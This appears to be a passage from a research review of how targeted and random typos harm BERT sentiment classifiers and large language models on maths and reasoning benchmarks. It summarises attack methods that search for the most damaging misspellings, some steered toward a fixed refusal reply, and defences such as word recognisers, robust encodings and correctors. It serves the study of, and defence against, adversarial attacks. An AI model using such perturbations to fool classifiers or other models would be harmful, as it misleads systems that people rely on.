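*Accuracy in % on SST reviews when an attack searches for the most harmful edits. "Words wrong" is the recogniser's own error rate when nearly every longer word has a random typo.*

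The best version of the recogniser raised BERT's accuracy under a one-character attack from 45.8% to 75.0%, restoring about two thirds of the 44.5 points that BERT had lost. It lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.0 points. Swaps did no harm with this version, because it ignores the order of a word's inner letters.

Training BERT on misspelled reviews that had fooled it raised its accuracy under attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Ma and colleagues got much better results from training on typos, but they tested with random typos, so this kind of training may help mostly against typos that weren't chosen to fool the model.

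The version with a second recogniser got the fewest words wrong, but the version that inserted *a* protected BERT better. The paper explains this by counting how many different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling one word in every allowed way, since fewer outputs give the attacker fewer chances to find a harmful one. For every 100 misspellings, the version with a second recogniser produced 14.7 different outputs, the version that inserted *a* produced 11.3, and the version that kept unknown words produced 30.3.

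Replacing an unreadable word with *a* doesn't recover it, so the 75.0% figure doesn't show how many damaged words were recoverable. Part of the improvement comes from weakening the search.

Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, found something similar with a corrector that makes better use of context. Their best models corrected about 80% of nearly 70,000 spelling mistakes, mostly from texts by learners of English. They put one of these models in front of an older word-level sentiment classifier and repeated the attack. With one edit, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 63.2% for the earlier recogniser that kept unknown words. The gain was larger with two edits (58.0% against 52.4%), but there was almost no gain for a classifier that read single characters.

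### Giving similar words the same code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, avoided having to guess the right word. They took 100,000 common words and linked any two that could turn into the same misspelling. For example, *at* and *abet* can both become *aet*. They then sorted the words into groups and, before both training and testing, replaced each word with the most frequent word in its group. A misspelling goes into the group of the most frequent word it could have come from, so *aet* becomes *at*.

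One version puts all linked words in the same group, even if they are linked only through other words. A more balanced version keeps frequent words like *at* and *about* apart, but a typo will sometimes move a rare word into a different group.

The attacker could put one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. This allows about 10⁹⁷ versions of an average SST-2 review. But with the balanced groups, BERT received the same input for every version of a review in 66% of cases, and nearly all the other reviews produced few enough distinct inputs for the researchers to test every one.

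| System | Accuracy, no typos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 |
| BERT with the earlier word recogniser | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| BERT with all linked words grouped | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| BERT with balanced groups | 83.1 | 80.7 |

*Accuracy in % on SST-2 with up to one typo in every word.*

The attack figures in the first two rows come from a limited search, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower. Those in the last two rows are exact. The encodings nearly eliminated the harm from typos but lowered accuracy on clean text by more than 10 points. They are a poor choice for someone worried about accidental typos, because a single typo in a random word lowered the accuracy of Sun's BERT by only 6.8 points, even when a search chose the typo.

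The loss of accuracy on undamaged text was much smaller when the attacker could only reorder the inner letters of words. Scrambling reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 93.8% to 28.1%. Jones and colleagues then gave the same code to all words with the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order. Accuracy was 93.2%, with or without scrambling. The scrambled text therefore still contained nearly all the evidence for the label, but ordinary BERT failed to use it.

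The result is less clear for typos that add, remove or replace letters. The 10-point loss shows that the encoding discarded useful distinctions. But the encoding also ignored context, which a person would use, so a perfect corrector would lose less.

### Does correction close the gap?

None of these studies compared targeted and random typos with a corrector in place, but the figures from Jones and colleagues limit how large the gap could be. With balanced groups, accuracy is at least 80.7% wherever the typos are, and by Sun's way of counting it is at most the 83.1% for clean text. Accuracy under targeted and random typos can therefore differ by at most 2.4 points, compared with 17.1 for a single typo in Sun's experiment. This limit applies only to the typos that Jones and colleagues allowed, but it suggests that the gap depends heavily on how a model handles spelling. The encoding narrows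 the gap partly by discarding information.

An ordinary spelling corrector would probably lift both accuracy figures without making them equal. Suppose it repairs 80% of typos, in informative and random words alike. The earlier rough estimates for typos without a search were a loss of 8.8 points in the most informative word and 2.3 in a random one. Correction would leave a fifth of each:

$$0.2 \times 8.8 \approx 1.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 2.3 \approx 0.5.$$

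The gap would shrink from about 6.4 points to 1.3, but a targeted typo would still do almost four times as much harm.

A typo search weakens the corrector in both settings because it needs only one misspelling to get through. If each misspelling has an independent 80% chance of being repaired, the corrector repairs all of three misspellings 51% of the time and all of ten 11%.

The corrector might also repair informative words less often, because many of them are rare. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, about 5% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. On a paraphrase task, the version that inserts *a* lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it altered correctly spelled names. Names are often the most important words in a question, so in question answering, correction could increase the ratio of harm from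 targeted typos to harm from random ones.

Gao and colleagues put an automatic corrector in front of their word-level network on a four-class task. Their targeted attack had reduced the network's accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. With the corrector, accuracy was 82% for insertions, 77% for swaps, 75% for replaced letters and 62% for deletions. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy with the corrector was 34%. The researchers chose these misspellings by attacking the network without a corrector, so an attack designed to find errors the corrector misses would probably have done more damage. They didn't test the corrector on random typos.

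### When the typo is another word

Correction is hardest when a typo produces a real word. If a typist misses the first letter of *never* in "The film is never dull", the sentence becomes "The film is ever dull", which is grammatical and means the opposite. A spell checker that looks up each word separately does not detect the error.

A corrector that uses context has to weigh two things: how well each candidate fits the sentence, and how likely a typist is to produce the observed letters when intending that candidate. Suppose, for illustration, that *never* has a probability of 0.02 in this position and *ever* 0.001. A typist who means *ever* types it correctly 98% of the time, and a typist who means *never* drops the *n* once in a thousand times. The scores are

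$$\text{ever: } 0.001 \times 0.98 \approx 0.00098, \qquad \text{never: } 0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.00002.$$

The corrector keeps *ever* because it rates it about 49 times as likely as *never*, even though the context favours *never* by 20 to 1. If the typist had doubled a letter and written *nevver*, the corrector would easily have chosen *never*, because no other common word is so close.

A corrector can give less weight to the letters. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) multiplies BERT's estimate of how well a word fits the context by a score that falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each changed letter. With the same context probabilities, *never* would outscore *ever* by 20 to 2.7. But this corrector would also change a correct "ever dull" to "never dull". Keller and colleagues found that their system introduced some errors into clean sentences. It also turned a badly misspelled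 "running in some grass", where *some* had become *sum*, into the fluent but inaccurate "rolling in the grass".

Keller and colleagues also had 27 paid online workers restore damaged sentences. The workers did about as well as the best version of the system and failed in similar ways. In one severely damaged sentence, *access* had become *essacf*, which a worker restored as *escape*, the system as *space*, and an ordinary spell checker as *essay*. When the researchers removed the system's parts one at a time, performance fell most without the letter comparison, because context alone often wasn't enough to identify a word. Recovery therefore depends on how many letters survive.

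Misspellings that could come from two different words are a milder version of the same problem. Jayanthi and colleagues collected 322 of them, such as *whitch*, which could mean *witch* or *which*. Their best model corrected 72.1%, while a corrector that ignored context could have corrected at most half.

Sperduti and Moreo note that people sometimes lengthen words like *wow* to emphasize an opinion, so a corrector that restores the standard spelling can remove part of the sentiment.

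Real-word errors should be more common in tests like Sun's than in everyday typing. There are five ways to delete a letter from *never* and four ways to swap adjacent letters, and only one of the nine gives *ever*. A careless typist will rarely make that mistake, but a search that tries all nine will find it and keep it if it flips the label.

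## Does the place of a typo still matter in large language models?

Typos still harm the large language models behind today's chatbots more when they fall in a part of the text that matters. This is true even though these models have billions of parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT, were probably trained on far more misspelled text, and write out their answers instead of choosing between a few labels. The clearest evidence comes from school maths problems. Nobody seems to have used one of these models to repeat Sun's comparison of targeted and random typos in sentiment classification.

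### Typos in the relevant part of a maths problem

The most controlled test of placement is in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. The researchers tested four publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, with seven to nine billion parameters each, on problems from GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school maths word problems from GSM8K. They made two versions of each problem by swapping neighbouring letters, one with the swaps in the information needed for the solution and one with the swaps in an equally long stretch of irrelevant text.

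Swaps in the relevant information lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant text. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point loss runs from −1.2 to 6.2 points, so typos in the irrelevant text may not have reduced accuracy.

The researchers chose where to put the typos by the meaning of the text and didn't search for harmful misspellings. The gap therefore can't come from a typo search or from an importance score that picks out unstable positions. But the irrelevant text is useless by design, so the closest comparison in Sun's results is between the most and least informative words (23.9 points against 1.2). A random typo in an ordinary maths problem would often hit something relevant and do more than 2.5 points of damage.

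The researchers also looked at ordinary GSM8K problems in which the swaps fell by chance. They had 237 cases where a model had solved the undamaged problem. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap hit a number and in 33% otherwise. In odds, that is

$$\frac{0.77 / 0.23}{0.33 / 0.67} \approx 6.8$$

times as high. Once the analysis took account of whether a swap had hit a number, the share of damaged tokens no longer helped to predict which answers would fail.

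Numbers are a special case, though. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer. A model or a person who solved the new problem correctly would still be marked wrong. Some of the harm therefore comes from lost information, as when *never* becomes *ever*. The 33% failure rate also shouldn't be compared with the result for Sun's single typo, because the researchers damaged 10% of the words, which is probably four or five typos per problem.

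### Sun's procedure on large models

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, came closest to repeating Sun's method. Their program also targets words with large gradients and searches for harmful misspellings. Unlike Sun's, it draws the candidate misspellings at random and keeps the one that most increases the probability of a fixed reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." For comparison, they put the same number of errors in random words.

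| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four targeted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

*Accuracy in %, averaged over three sets of reasoning questions.*

Four targeted typos lowered Mistral-7B's score by 11.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for four random ones. The paper reports a loss of 6.3 points for Gemma-7B, but the scores it lists differ by 8.3. A single targeted typo lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, a much smaller drop than the one Sun and colleagues found with BERT.

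The random version had no typo search, so this gap combines the choice of word with the choice of misspelling. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the choice of replacement alone. They replaced tokens at random positions in Wikipedia text, either with random tokens or with the most harmful ones they could find using gradients. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random replacements and to 5.38 with harmful ones. The increase was about 1.6 times as large with harmful replacements, although both versions changed the same positions. Whole-token replacements aren't typos, but a similar effect probably explains part of the gap that Gan and colleagues found.

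Tailoring typos to the model being tested can't easily explain all of the gap between searched and random typos. The search for the Vicuna-33B typos ran on Mistral-7B and never tried them on Vicuna, yet they lowered Vicuna's score by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos. The search could have favoured misspellings that are hard for any model to read, or words that any model needs.

### Fragments and attention

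Typos hurt accuracy most on maths problems, but they affect other texts too. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also covers yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and choosing the best continuation of a text (HellaSwag). With 10% of words damaged, the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" left accuracy at 84.0%, so longer text wasn't the main problem.

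The researchers attribute the harm to fragmentation, as in BERT, and to its effect on attention. Attention weights set how much each position contributes when a layer recomputes a vector. They add up to 1, so any weight on a stray fragment is unavailable to the rest of the text. In one example, typos lengthened a problem from 48 tokens to 63, the damaged fragments received 67% of the attention, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

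How much attention a typo diverts doesn't show how much harm it will do. The Llama model gave less attention to damaged fragments on GSM8K than on BoolQ, yet it lost much more accuracy on GSM8K. In the GSM-IC test, fragments drew attention whether the typos were in relevant or irrelevant text, but only those in relevant text clearly did harm. The researchers conclude that the damage depends on whether the rest of the text can replace what the typo destroyed. The quantities in a maths problem, like the names in SQuAD questions, usually appear only once.

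To separate the effect on attention from the effect on word content, they ran the models on damaged GSM8K problems and restored parts of the undamaged computation. They put back the original attention weights, the original embeddings, or both, and measured the share of the lost accuracy that returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

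| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Word content only | 56 | 25 | −27 | 21 |
| Both | 71 | 54 | 45 | −50 |

*Recovery in %, with 100 problems per model. Negative figures mean that accuracy fell further.*

Swaps had lowered the Llama model's score by 34 points. Restoring both the attention and the content recovered about 24 of those points, while restoring only the attention lowered the score by another 14. Correct attention seems to hurt when it leads the model to a damaged word, because the model then collects the wrong content. Restoring the content helps little if the model attends to something else.

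Restoring only one part did not reliably help. This is more informative than the gain from restoring both, which is unsurprising because restoring both nearly gives the model the original problem. The Qwen figures are mostly noise, since swaps had lowered that model's score by only 14 points and a recovery of −50% is seven problems. The experiment used only GSM8K and a single swap rate, so its results may not apply to other tasks.

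Simply reducing the attention to odd-looking fragments lowered scores further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The models evidently still recover part of the damaged word from its fragments.

### How good the case against fragmentation is

The researchers tested whether fragmentation matters apart from text length by adding neutral words to the clean problems until they were as long as the damaged ones. The Llama model's accuracy was 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swaps. Swaps therefore did less harm than padding, although they split words about as much as neighbouring-key errors did. With 500 problems, differences of two points could easily be due to chance.

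A statistical analysis of 4,160 cases from all four tasks provides stronger evidence. The more a typo fragmented the text, the more likely a correct answer was to become wrong, even after the researchers accounted for the change in length.

The losses also vary a lot within the paper. With neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words, the same Llama model lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main experiment, 5 in the length test and 38 in a test on 100 problems. The experiments used different samples of problems and sometimes different prompts, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments.

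A test on a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, compared errors that split words to different degrees:

| Error | Words affected (%) | New tokens (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Sound-alike words | 10 | 0 | 93 |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| Swap | 10 | 4.8 | 79 |
| Lookalike characters | 10 | 6.1 | 91 |
| Lookalike characters | 20 | 15.4 | 93 |

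*Results on 100 problems. New tokens are a percentage of the tokens in the undamaged text.*

The researchers suggest that lookalike characters, which are typical errors in scanned text, did little harm because the resulting pieces follow patterns from the model's training data, while swaps produce unfamiliar pieces.

Swapped digits could be another reason. If lookalike errors left most numbers readable and swaps turned numbers into other numbers, swaps would do more harm on GSM8K even if the fragments made no difference. This is consistent with the main results, in which all four smaller models lost clearly more from swaps than from neighbouring-key errors on GSM8K, while neighbouring-key errors did slightly more harm on BoolQ.

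Models can also cope with much worse fragmentation when every letter is correct. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models GSM8K problems split into single-character tokens, without retraining the models.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
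| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

*Accuracy on GSM8K in %. The number after each name gives its parameters in billions.*

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked inside three models for the source of this robustness. At each layer, they checked whether the model's internal vectors resembled the embeddings of the original whole tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, about 96% of the tokens were recovered, and accuracy on four sets of questions fell by only 3.5 to 7.8 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the recovered words from the early layers onward, but changed little when they removed them only from later layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers made the words harder to recover.

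Recovery doesn't explain every difference between models. Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt only 51% to 55% of the tokens by this measure but lost no more than 9.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt more of them, 56% to 71%, yet lost more than 30 points.

Training seems to produce this tolerance. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split text into different valid tokens, for example *probable* into *prob* and *able*, and measured how far the new split moved the internal vectors of the language model OLMo-2-7B. As training progressed, the shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, and the shift caused by typos shrank in the same way.

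These experiments make it unlikely that splitting a word is harmful in itself. But a typo also changes the word's letters, so a model that can rebuild *inspire* from its seven separate letters in order may still fail to rebuild it from *inspird*.

### Why repairs didn't help

If the harm comes from unreadable words, correcting them should remove it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested several ways of correcting them with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 questions for each test. Before correction, neighbouring-key errors had reduced the number of correct answers by 10 on BoolQ and 16 on GSM8K, and swaps had reduced it by 10 and 14.

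A spell checker recovered three of the lost answers on BoolQ and two on GSM8K when the typos were neighbouring-key errors. When they were swaps, it lost one more answer on BoolQ and four more on GSM8K, because it sometimes replaced a damaged word with the wrong dictionary word. Warning the model that the text might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four tests.

Asking the model to correct the text first recovered eight answers on GSM8K with neighbouring-key errors and none with swaps. On BoolQ, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Having the 70-billion-parameter model correct the text solved that problem for neighbouring-key errors but did not help in the other three tests.

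The researchers then built a detector that found damaged words fairly well (F1 of 0.77 to 0.81) and a corrector that restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time. Accuracy still didn't clearly improve for any of the four models on either task. Wrong corrections probably cancelled out the right ones, since a fluent but incorrect word changes the meaning without leaving any sign of an error.

Restoring the exact original tokens returned accuracy to normal in all four models, which the researchers note had to happen because it recreates the undamaged problem. This sets an upper limit on what a corrector could achieve, but a real corrector can't reach that limit when a number's digits are swapped, because the altered number is also valid.

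This may be why the results look worse than those for the word recogniser in front of BERT, which restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to a one-character attack on film reviews. An opinion word has a dictionary form and can often be guessed from the rest of the review.

### Do larger models cope better?

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy to typos, though how much smaller depends on the measure. The MULTYPO study, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models on five kinds of task in up to 12 languages. It placed typos without regard to each word's importance and left numbers unchanged. The table shows the losses at a 10% typo rate for the instruction-tuned models, which had extra training to follow requests.

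| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

*Loss as a share of the score without typos. The losses in points follow from the published scores and percentages.*

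Typos lowered the Gemma models' scores by 9.9% in the smallest model and 3.7% in the largest, but the loss in points was almost the same because the smallest model scored about 24 without typos and the largest about 61. The percentage loss is probably the better guide to how often a typo spoils an answer that the model would otherwise get right. Even by that measure, the Qwen models did not improve steadily with size.

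Typos also affected some languages more than others, which the averages don't show. With a 10% typo rate, the Gemma models' scores fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2.0% in English, which suggests that blind typos at this rate do little harm in the dominant language of most training text. Neither instruction tuning nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made the models more resistant to typos, though instruction tuning did raise their scores.

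Larger models also coped better with typos in important words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tested whether models could name the word that fits a definition. With one blind typo in the token with the highest gradient score, Gemma 2 still gave the right word in 86% of cases with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. The test used only definitions that each model already answered correctly and with high confidence, so typos might do more harm on ordinary questions. It also didn't include typos in random tokens, so it doesn't show whether the gap between targeted and random typos shrinks as models grow.

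They also found a small group of neurons (single units inside the network) that were unusually active when the text contained typos. Switching off the 0.5% most active ones lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on text with typos, but also from 100% to 84% on clean text. The model apparently processes misspelled words with many of the same neurons that it uses for normal ones.

*LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell steadily as typos increased, and that larger models weren't always more robust. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal exam questions. All three models it tested did worse, but by different amounts, and adding more typos didn't always lower accuracy further.

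In one sample of 100 GSM8K problems, neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by only about one point, but swaps lowered it by 13. Scale seems to help most when the original word can still be recovered from the typo.

### When the model reasons before answering

A model that reasons at length before answering has more opportunity to work out a misspelled word. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most capable system in any of these tests, with its reasoning switched off and on.

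| System | No typos | Neighbouring-key errors | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

*Accuracy in %, averaged over the four tasks, with typos in 10% of words.*

Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning on. The researchers suggest that an early misreading affects more steps when the chain of reasoning is longer.

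The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each average for the OpenAI models covers 400 questions, 100 from each task. If the four scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the 5.4-point difference would be

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.908 \times 0.092 + 0.815 \times 0.185 + 0.905 \times 0.095 + 0.758 \times 0.242}{400}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

The tests reused the same questions, which should make the true error somewhat smaller, but the difference could still be partly due to chance. The safer conclusion is that reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 from typos. On GSM8K, swaps lowered its accuracy from 96% to 73% with reasoning on. If many of those swaps changed a number, careful reasoning would have correctly solved a different problem from the original.

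Reasoning did help in the study by Zhuo and colleagues, who inserted an invisible character after every character of a problem. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B on GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 43.4% without reasoning, and from 95.6% to 57.5% with it. Telling the reasoning model to remove the extra characters raised its accuracy to 72.8%. Without reasoning, showing the model one worked example of a cleaned-up problem raised accuracy to 78.8%.

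The two studies damaged text in different ways. Invisible characters follow a regular pattern and leave every original letter and digit in the text, so a model that notices the pattern can recover the whole problem. That is harder with ordinary typos, which follow no pattern and can destroy information. Asking a model to rewrite text with such typos gives it another chance to change something important.

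### Sentiment classification by large models

The closest evidence for sentiment is in Polish. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned a small Polish RoBERTa classifier and scored its words with SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by comparing predictions with different words present. They damaged the highest-scoring words and prompted three large models with the texts, without giving any examples.

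| Reviews | Bielik | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop, rated 1 to 5 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 34.6 |
| Medicine and hotels | 30.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Products and universities | 43.2 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

*Share of correct labels (%) that became wrong after neighbouring-key errors in important words, averaged over different numbers of damaged words.*

Typos in important words can therefore still mislead large models about sentiment. Bielik did worse than Mistral on all three sets, although it was built specifically for Polish. But these rates are a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that gives almost every text the same label will rarely change its answer, whatever the typos. One of the small classifiers did this on a different task, and the researchers left it out.

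Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared typos in important words with typos in random words on the small classifiers, and used those tests to choose SHAP as their importance score. Their figures for the large models cover only typos in important words, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the choice of word. Those words were also chosen for their importance to a different, smaller model. If a large model relied on other words, typos in those might do more harm.

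Some evidence suggests that the gap between targeted and random typos will be smaller in points for large models than Sun and colleagues found with BERT. In the MULTYPO study, typos hurt judgments of whether one sentence follows from another far less than they hurt maths, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept its accuracy on yes/no questions under both kinds of typo. If large models are as sturdy in sentiment classification, a random typo will rarely change the label, and a targeted one will change it only by removing evidence that the rest of the review doesn't supply. The ratio of the targeted loss to the random loss could still be as large as it was for BERT, or larger, since Gan and colleagues found that four random typos lowered the scores of two of their three models by less than one point.
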